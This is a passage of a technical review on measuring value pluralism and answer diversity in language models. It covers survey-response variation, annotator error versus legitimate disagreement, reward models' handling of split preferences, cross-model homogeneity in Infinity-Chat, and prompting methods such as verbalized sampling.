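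An average near the center is also ambiguous. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 300 configurations each, varying the language, wording, option order and other features. Most models leaned left-libertarian on average, but the smallest scored near the center. A model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option, also scores near the center once researchers average over all the option orders, so Debevc and colleagues warn against reading such a score as moderation. A single run can instead make a guessing model look mildly partisan, because by their calculation random answers vary by about two points on an economic axis that runs from −10 to 10.

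Averaging is least useful for measuring variety itself. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) pooled answers to 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question because trivial changes, such as whether "God" was capitalized, sometimes altered the result. Pooling gives a steadier estimate of how often a model chooses each answer. But in the opening example, pooling would give Model 2 an even split, even though it always gives the same answer to any one version of the question. If people are also split evenly, the model will appear to match them perfectly. Researchers who want to claim distributional pluralism should therefore report the results for each wording and order as well as the pooled results.

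Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of different people. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight recent models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. They ran it ten times per model and compared the results with those of 5,171 adults. Each model's answers varied little from run to run, and even the differences between models were smaller than those between people.

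### Randomness as a source of variety

Open-ended answers have no options to reorder, and some of their variety comes from the sampling temperature. Yang and colleagues tested whether the extra variety at a higher temperature resembles the variety in what people write. In one of their three tasks, the alternative-uses task, people and models think of uses for a rope. This task doesn't measure values, but it shows what randomness can and can't add to the variety of answers.

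Software first converts each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings are close together. The researchers measure the distance from each human response to its 15th-nearest human neighbor and take the median of these distances as the radius *ε*. If *H* is the set of human responses, *M* the set of model responses and *d* the distance to the nearest member of a set, then

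$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|\{h \in H : d(h, M) \le \varepsilon\}|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{In-boundary rate} = \frac{|\{m \in M : d(m, H) \le \varepsilon\}|}{|M|}$$

Coverage is the share of human responses with a model response nearby. The in-boundary rate, which serves as the measure of validity, is the share of model responses with a human response nearby. Each calculation compared 2,000 model responses with 2,000 reference human responses. Another 2,000 human responses provided the benchmark.

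| | Coverage at 0.3 | Coverage at 1.0 | In-boundary at 0.3 | In-boundary at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The benchmark sample of people had a coverage of 0.89 and an in-boundary rate of 0.90. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 more than doubled the models' average coverage and modestly lowered their in-boundary rate. At the higher temperature, the models covered about 570 more of the 2,000 human responses, and about 110 more of their own 2,000 responses fell outside the boundary.

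Yang and colleagues suggest that responses outside the boundary are arguably less useful. But people's responses fell outside it slightly more often than the models' did at a temperature of 1.0. The measure can't distinguish a person's idea for a use that nobody else mentioned from a model's nonsense, because both fall outside the boundary.

Randomness helps here because the models have learned many more uses than they give at a low temperature. But raising the temperature can't make a rare idea more likely than a common one, and its effect doesn't depend on what people think. Suppose a model has an 88% chance of answering "yes" to a survey question. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers this to 73%. If 73% of people say "yes", the model now matches them, but if 95% do, its error has grown from 7 percentage points to 22.

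Even at a temperature of 1.0, the models covered little more than half of what an equally large sample of people covered, and the shortfall was greatest for unusual responses. As the number of responses from Ministral 8B grew from 200 to 2,000, its coverage rose from 52% to 70% of the human benchmark. But its relative coverage of the least typical 30% of human responses fell from 51% to 41%, because additional people covered those responses faster than additional model runs did.

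Combining models also had limited benefits. When Yang and colleagues split the 2,000 responses among all five models at both temperatures, coverage was 0.56, below the 0.62 for Ministral 8B alone. Keeping all 20,000 responses, ten times as many as people had given, raised coverage to 84% of the human benchmark.

The gain from a higher temperature also depends on the task. In Harry Potter fan fiction, raising the temperature increased average coverage only from 0.40 to 0.53, compared with 0.89 for people. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the variety within a model's responses correlated only weakly with coverage in that task (0.35), and more strongly for the uses of a rope (0.69). Two models can write equally varied stories even if one covers far more of what people write.

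These figures depend on distance being a fair measure of similarity. In a check of the rope task, human and model judges found 77% of the covered pairs clearly similar, but also 23% of the uncovered pairs. The five models are small and now old. Yang and colleagues also used only one prompt per task and two temperatures, so it is unknown how much rewording the prompts would add to coverage, or at what temperature the models' responses would start to diverge from what people write.

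## Telling real disagreement from error in human judgments

Tests of pluralism treat people's recorded answers as the standard, but people misread questions, click the wrong option and get distracted. Suppose 90% of a population hold one view and 10% another, and a survey records one answer in ten wrongly. Of the minority's 10 percentage points, 9 end up in the right column. Another 9 points arrive by mistake from the majority, so the minority appears to be 18%. For a question with two options, a true share *p* and an error rate *e*, the recorded share *q* is

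$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If 10% of people hold the minority view on a yes-or-no question, and 10% of each side mark the wrong answer by mistake, a survey would show 18% holding the minority view. Compared with that survey, a model that gave the true 10% would seem to be off by 8 points, while a model that gave 18% would look perfect. Surveying more people doesn't help, because a larger survey contains the same proportion of errors. These random errors push results toward an even split, so even a unanimous population would appear to have a minority of 10%.

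### Mistakes and defensible readings in VariErr

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for separating mistakes by annotators, the people who label data, from disagreements for which they have good reasons. The paper uses natural language inference, a task in which people read a premise and decide whether it makes a second sentence true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The task has little to do with values, but the same procedure could work for moral or political judgments.

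Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The four could give an item several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four read all the explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

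In one item, the premise is that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second sentence is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation | Author's later verdict | Verdicts of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (two annotators) | The text doesn't give the highest price | Both accept | All accept |
| Contradiction | The text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejects | Two accept, one rejects |
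| Entailment | A piece of newspaper costs $5 | Rejects | All reject |

Only "neutral" survives. The item first looked like a three-way disagreement, but two of the three labels were mistakes by their authors' own account.

If we count each label once per item, the 500 items had 878 labels, of which 129 were errors. Removing the errors lowered the average from 1.76 labels per item to 1.50. By that measure, about a third of the variety beyond one label per item was error, and two thirds was disagreement that people still defended. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

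Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried letting a majority of the other three annotators decide whether to keep each label. This left 642 labels and raised agreement to 0.69. Deleting labels that most of the other annotators reject is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figure doesn't show that the rule is better. In the newspaper item, it would have kept "contradiction", which the annotator who chose it had since withdrawn.

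Annotators' verdicts on their own labels are imperfect too. They saw one another's explanations while judging their own, so some may have withdrawn a reasonable label because their colleagues disagreed, and others may have defended a mistake. The error rate was also measured on items chosen for being contentious, so it would probably differ on other items.

### Predicting which annotator will disagree

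Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems to predict how people's judgments differ. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which had 15 teams and four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the VariErr items. Systems predicted the distribution of labels for each item in one task and each annotator's own label in the other. The organizers used only the first-round labels from VariErr, so a system scored higher by predicting mistakes that annotators later took back.

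The three best teams predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined the predictions into a distribution. The second-place team gave a language model ten examples of an annotator's past labels (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The winning team found that such examples helped greatly and demographics added almost nothing, although another team benefited from using nationality and ethnicity.

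Performance varied by dataset. On the VariErr items, the best system had an error rate of 12%, compared with 35% for always predicting the most frequent label. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the figures were 29% and 32%. VariErr was easier because the same four people labeled every item, and the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which can make the label almost obvious. Every annotator in the test was also in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system can anticipate disagreement among people it has no data on.

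Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, went back to both rounds of VariErr to ask where the disagreement came from. They treat a label as a measurement. What annotator *i* considers the right label for item *j* combines a reading that people share with a stable personal departure from it:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

The recorded label also reflects the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting habits, such as carelessness, and momentary lapses.

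Chew and colleagues found that the main source of error depended on how they defined error. When they defined it as departing from the consensus, error varied more across items than across annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they defined it as rejecting one's own label, error varied a lot across annotators (1.19) and hardly at all across items (0.05). Labels for ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds of being rejected by the person who gave them. People thus tended to stand by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when other annotators disagreed.

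Chew and colleagues conclude that the VariErr data fit the view that annotators have stable individual readings better than the view that each item has a single right answer. Four people are a small sample for that conclusion. An annotator who rejects many of their own labels may have been careless in the first round or unusually strict in the second. Chew and colleagues also caution that two annotators can agree consistently because they share a shortcut or a misunderstanding, so a stable pattern does not prove that a perspective is legitimate.

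### Asking the same people again

In a test-retest study, the same people answer the same questions twice, some time apart. No model can predict the chance variation in their answers, so this inconsistency limits the score any model can reach.

The opening example shows the limit on a model's score. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, a person's two answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that predicted everyone's true view correctly would match 90% of the recorded answers, the highest score possible. This is higher than people's 82% agreement with themselves because the retest compares two error-prone answers, while the model's score involves only one. A model that beats the retest figure is therefore not necessarily a better guide to people's views than the people themselves.

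In a retest, someone who misreads a question the same way twice looks consistent, and so does someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it. But someone who has changed their mind for good reasons looks unreliable.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset with a retest. The researchers gave 2,058 Americans 500 questions in three waves, covering personality, reasoning, economic choices and classic psychology experiments. In a fourth wave, participants answered 88 of the questions again, two to four weeks after first answering them. The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's other answers, and had it predict the answers to the repeated questions. Predictions on a numerical scale earned partial credit for being close.

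| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same person, asked again | 81.72% |
| Digital twin (GPT-4.1-mini) | 71.72% |
| Random guessing | 59.17% |

Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reached about 88% of the human retest accuracy. By the same calculation, random guessing reaches 72%. The twins scored 12.55 points above guessing and the human retest scored 22.55 points above it, so the twins covered 56% of the gap. The same caution applies to a figure they cite from earlier work, in which simulations built from interviews with more than 1,000 people reached 85% of participants' own consistency.

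Individual answers shifted between waves, but the share of participants who would buy a product at a given price was practically identical both times. This shows that the survey is repeatable, but not that its shares are correct. The survey in the opening example would give the same incorrect figure of 18% for the minority in both waves.

The twins' average accuracy also doesn't show that they rarely gave an answer common among participants. In one question, participants could take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine in each wave, but only 4% of the twins did. The split among participants is so large and stable that it is unlikely to be noise.

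*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) extends the dataset with new answers from the same participants, which other researchers can match to the originals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that predicting held-out answers accurately doesn't establish how many real people a researcher could do without.

### Who disagrees, and how few of them there are

Anonymous ratings can show that people disagree, but not whether the same people dissent each time or whether the dissenters have anything in common. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) uses pseudonymous IDs to link each rating to the participant's age, religion, ethnicity and other details, along with a description of their values in their own words. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, chose their own topics, talked with 21 language models and rated the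 responses from 1 to 100.

Linking judgments to participants' details reveals effects that an average hides. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. All-white groups seemed to choose slightly better for the American sample as a whole than representative groups, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

The links also show how few people a big dataset can include from some groups. PRISM has 42 Jewish participants, 31 Muslim, 21 non-binary and five Hindu. Of the 50 people born in the Middle East, 47 come from Israel. Because participants chose their own topics, people in the same group rarely rated answers to the same question. Kirk and colleagues found seven religious and seven irreligious participants in one cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists.

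For a random sample of *n* people, the standard error of a share *p* is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 15 of the 30 people in a subgroup agree with a statement, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true share could be anywhere from 32 to 68%. A difference between two such subgroups would have to exceed about 25 points to be statistically significant. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 people per subgroup.

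Sampling error also affects models' scores. If a group is evenly divided and a model predicts 50%, the prediction will still differ from the result in a sample of 30 people by about 7 percentage points on average. Recording errors can make a minority view look more common than it is. If three of the 30 people hold a view and one answer in ten is recorded incorrectly, the view will appear to have 5.4 supporters on average.

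Some of PRISM's regional differences may be due to chance because some regional groups are small. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants born in Africa than it did overall, but that group had only 118 people, 91 of them from South Africa. Rankings from random samples of 100 participants were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to separate. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is too small to test many combinations of participant characteristics.

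### Why people prefer different responses

Developers who train assistants on human preferences also have to decide what a split among annotators means. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of responses. Annotators preferred opposite responses, with at least one of them expressing more than a slight preference, in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

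| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

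Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects people's preferences, not carelessness. Much of it is about style, though, so a dataset full of disagreement may contain few conflicts of values. The researchers also relied on their own interpretations to identify the causes, and they agreed only moderately with one another. Unlike VariErr, the analysis had no second round in which annotators could confirm or withdraw their judgments, so it can't show how many of these preferences people would confirm if asked again.

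A reward model learns from such comparisons to score responses, and its scores then guide the assistant's training. The common Bradley–Terry method turns the scores *r* of two responses into a probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If annotators split evenly between two responses, a reward model should score them equally. But the reward models Zhang and colleagues tested often strongly favored one response. One model trained on HelpSteer2 scored the responses 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart where they strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't teach the models to distinguish agreement from disagreement. An assistant trained on these scores learns to satisfy only one side when people disagree.

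LLM judges also fail to reflect disagreement among people. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of the pairs on which they disagreed. When people were divided over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

Even equal scores would leave out something important, because they can't distinguish a pair that nobody cares about from one that divides people sharply. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each response's reward. The difference between two rewards then follows a normal distribution:

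$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

Here *ρ* accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and a difference of 1.5 or more in either direction counts as a strong preference. If the two means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two responses.

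On MultiPref, this method predicted individual preferences as well as the Bradley–Terry model did, at 66% accuracy. It was better at recognizing sharply divided pairs, scoring 0.62 to the Bradley–Terry model's 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it would still miss many of them.

### How cleaning data removes minority views

Developers have good reason to remove annotators' mistakes from their data, but the usual methods treat rarity as a sign of error. If five annotators label each item and the majority decides, a view held by 10% of people will win less than 1% of the time. Discarding contested items removes the evidence that anyone disagreed. The original release of HelpSteer2, which left out pairs with high disagreement, had about 10,000 pairs, compared with the 12,000 that Zhang and colleagues analyzed.

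VariErr gives an idea of how many legitimate judgments such methods would delete. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them in an earlier study. Of the 100 most suspicious labels, 35 were errors, and for the other 65, at least one annotator still stood by their explanation. The top 100 contained 46 errors when GPT-4 ranked the labels with access to the explanations, and 47 when they were ranked by the other annotators' verdicts. All three rankings did much better than chance, since a random 100 would contain about 15 errors, but deleting the top 100 from any of them would have removed more defensible labels than errors.

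Researchers can instead leave the answers alone and correct the totals. Rearranging the opening formula gives

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

To estimate the true share of people who hold a minority view, researchers can subtract the error rate from the recorded share and divide by one minus twice the error rate. With a recorded share of 18% and an error rate of 10%, this gives 0.08/0.8, which is the true share of 10%. A retest can supply the error rate, since 82% agreement between two answers implies that one in ten answers is wrong. This assumes that errors are random, equally common in both groups and unrelated to real changes of mind. The error rate also has to be accurate, because an estimate of 18% in this example would reduce the minority to zero.

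The correction can't identify which answers are wrong, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to keep a particular judgment. That decision requires asking the person who made the judgment. In VariErr, the second round took each annotator about 15 hours for 500 items, on top of 26 hours for the first.

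## Similar answers from different models: Infinity-Chat and the dispute over training

Developers who clean their training data by majority vote risk losing minority views. If several companies train their models in similar ways, those models may lose the same views, and someone who asks three assistants for advice could get the same opinion from all three. Researchers have measured how similar different models' answers are, but they disagree about how much of the similarity is real and whether post-training causes it.

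### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended requests. GPT-4o selected them from 37,426 short English messages that users had sent to GPT-4, keeping those that allow more than one valid response. Creative writing is the most common type of request (58%), while 23% ask for analysis or interpretation and 15% for brainstorming, with some requests counted under several types. Many of the requests, such as those for a motto or a product description, have little to do with values.

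The researchers tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 of these questions. Each model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. An embedding model then converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

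A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have almost nothing in common. Answers to different questions typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Answers from two different models were nearly as close, with average similarity from 0.71 to 0.82. Some had the same wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. In the study's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

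Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each question and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own style and ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The models therefore overlap a great deal but still differ.

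### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that answers to unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same question share a topic, a language and usually a format even if their ideas differ. They took answers from 43 of the original models, had a language model label the main idea of each, and compared only answers to the same question with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of the pairs scored above 0.8. When they used clusters of embeddings instead of labels, the median was 0.72 and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

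A pair that scores 0.8 may thus be a metaphor about a river and one about a thief. But in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. So some of the repetition is real, though less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled what each metaphor compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from the original models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. Of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81% used a river and 14% used weaving. The description of two main clusters was wrong, but correcting it makes the answers look more uniform, because one idea dominates. However, time is an unusually favorable example for showing uniformity, since it was the least varied of the 12 topics that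 Schaeffer and colleagues tried, by the original study's measure.

Neither study has a human sample for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might also choose that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The best evidence on how models compare with people comes from other tasks, such as listing uses for a rope, where Yang and colleagues found that models gave a narrower range of answers than an equally large sample of people.

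### How reward models rate equally good answers

A reward model should give about the same score to equally good answers to an open-ended question. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgments. They measured how strongly people's average ratings correlated with the scores from six reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score reflected the probability the model assigned to the answer.

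The correlations were lower among answers that people rated about equally, and also among answers on which people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly calibrated in these cases. But a correlation falls whenever the range of ratings narrows, even if the scores are just as accurate. Suppose a judge's score equals the average human rating plus a random error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of *σ*ₕ and the errors one of *σ*ₑ, the correlation is

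$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

When the average ratings and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the judge's scores and the average ratings is 0.71. Among answers whose ratings vary only half as much, it falls to 0.45, although the judge's errors are no larger. Disagreement among annotators also lowers the correlation, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when they are widely spread. Comparing the size of the errors would be a better test. The earlier finding that reward models strongly favor one response even when annotators are split is more direct evidence of the problem.

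### Counting distinct claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted claims to measure epistemic diversity, which they define as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of a model's answers. They gave 27 models from four families 200 requests, such as "write me an essay about", on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims. Software then put two claims in the same group if each implied the other.

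The diversity score, known in ecology as Hill–Shannon diversity, depends on the share *p* of claims in each group:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The score is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the model's answers, so a model with twice the score is effectively twice as diverse. A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If one claim accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, the model scores about 2.6.

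A larger sample tends to contain more rare claims, so some models would look more varied than others only because their samples were more complete. Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's completeness from the number of claims that appeared only once or twice, then reduced the samples to the same level of completeness. For comparison, they applied the same method to up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search.

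| Source of the claims | Average diversity |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| Models given passages from web pages | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google search | 3,110 |

The search results were at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's answers, so GPT-5's answers were at least 16% less diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison, describing GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied.

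Diversity rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. These gains are consistent with the results on repetition, because a model can mention more facts over 200 different requests and still answer any one of them the same way each time. In the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, newer models' answers to the same prompt still had an average similarity of 0.805. The trend ends in 2025, and large models were less diverse than small ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material.

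Giving models passages from web pages increased the diversity of their answers more for topics about the United States than for topics about many other countries, probably because the researchers ran the search from the United States. The increase was larger where the search results were more diverse (correlation 0.73 across 12 countries and the general topics). Wright and colleagues also found that the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than local-language Wikipedia for five of eight countries, and the reverse for none. The models answered in English, so the result may not hold for answers in other languages.

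A high score isn't necessarily good, because false claims also raise it. The score measures what a user could learn from hundreds of answers or dozens of web pages, but most people read only one or two. A list of facts about nuclear weapons can be long and varied but support only one position on whether countries should keep them.

### Lost views or better answers?

All these measurements describe finished assistants, so they can't show which part of training causes the similarity. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared models' output with the available training data and found the output much narrower. For example, models wrote only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. A lack of critical reviews in the data can't explain that. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, because post-trained models' answers vary less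 than base models' answers.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of this apparent loss is harmless. Suppose a base model answers a question about car-free streets five times, giving two short arguments for them, two against and one fragment of computer code. The post-trained version gives nearly the same long answer five times, but each answer includes the arguments from both sides, so a reader learns more from any one of them.

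To see whether this happens in practice, Lake and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 other open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, the chat version's answers were about 11 times as long. GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model. Word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat version.

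The researchers then checked what information the chat answers had lost. On the open-ended questions, they compared each chat answer with five answers from the base model. GPT-4 rated how much of the base answer's information the chat answer contained, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model usually took one side, while most of the chat version's answers presented both. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism to Overton pluralism.

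They also found that the base model could imitate the chat version without further training. When it was given example answers and a summary of what the chat version had written, its best attempts were nearly as similar to the chat version's answers as those answers were to one another. This suggests that post-training mostly selects from behavior the base model already has. But the summary contained much of the content, so the test is better evidence of what a base model can write than of which views it would produce unprompted.

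The study is too small to show that post-training preserves minority views. If a view appears in one out of 100 of a base model's answers, a sample of five has only a 5% chance of including it. Presenting "both sides" covers only two positions, far fewer than participants in OvertonBench held on the average question. The study used GPT-4 to determine what counted as helpful, and GPT-4 may undervalue views that assistants rarely express. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and English questions, and that their method can't detect views missing from the base model.

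### Answers that people prefer but models rarely give

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people rather than GPT-4 which answers they preferred. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants saw everyday requests, such as a message from someone struggling with a loss, and chose among four answers. Three were written to reflect different values, for example by drawing on religious faith, taking a secular approach or balancing the two.

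Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival, which stresses economic and physical security, to self-expression, which stresses individual autonomy. The researchers scored each person's choices from 0 to 1 on each dimension, with 0.5 for balanced answers. They then had 21 models write answers to the same requests and used a judge based on GPT-4o to score those answers.

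People's scores centered near "balanced" and spread widely in every country. The models' English answers were almost entirely on the side of secular and self-expression values, a range that matched only 41% of people's scores.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, and about 14 concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three written answers would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 on a dimension about a third of the time. But chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way while people's scores were centered near the middle.

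These results qualify Lake and colleagues' conclusion, because many people preferred the kinds of answers that models rarely gave. But the results don't refute it, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues didn't test whether base models give such answers more often.

A narrow range of answers also affects the next round of training, in which people choose among a model's answers. If all four answers to a grieving user are secular, someone who wanted a religious one can't show that by choosing. When models generated the four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasized survival.

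Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt named no particular values. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then tested whether this helps a model learn different preferences. Using questions from the PRISM dataset, they had the judge pick the answer that best fit a given value, such as tradition, and trained models on its choices. Models trained on independently generated answers beat the originals about as often as chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on answers that one model generated with the new method won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the experiment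 shows that the models could learn to give answers the judge favored, but not that people with traditional values would be more satisfied with them.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how people disagree about the same answers. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

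### A preference for familiar text

The way people rate answers could also make models less varied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favor text that seems familiar, even when it is no better than the alternatives. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. The researchers call this typicality bias and model a rater's reward for an answer *y* as

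$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log p(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *q* is the real quality of the answer, *p* is the probability that the base model gives it, and *ε* is noise. If *α* is positive, raters give extra credit for typical text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty, with strength *β*, for departing from the base model. With that penalty, the best possible trained model gives answers with probabilities proportional to

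$$p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta} \; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If *α* is twice *β*, the exponent of *p* is 3, and training changes the probabilities to 78%, 17% and 5%. Because the jokes are equally good, the change comes only from their familiarity. Different companies' models could converge in this way if their base models give the same jokes high probabilities.

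To estimate *α*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the preference dataset HelpSteer in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, which gave an *α* of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If the more typical answers were also clearer, raters had a good reason to prefer them, and these estimates of *α* are too high.

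The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. This helps because the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, while a request for a range of jokes typically gets a varied set. When asked directly to name a US state, models repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities they stated with verbalized sampling were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text.

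In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and raised human ratings by 25.7%. By the researchers' measure, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The gains were larger for more capable models.

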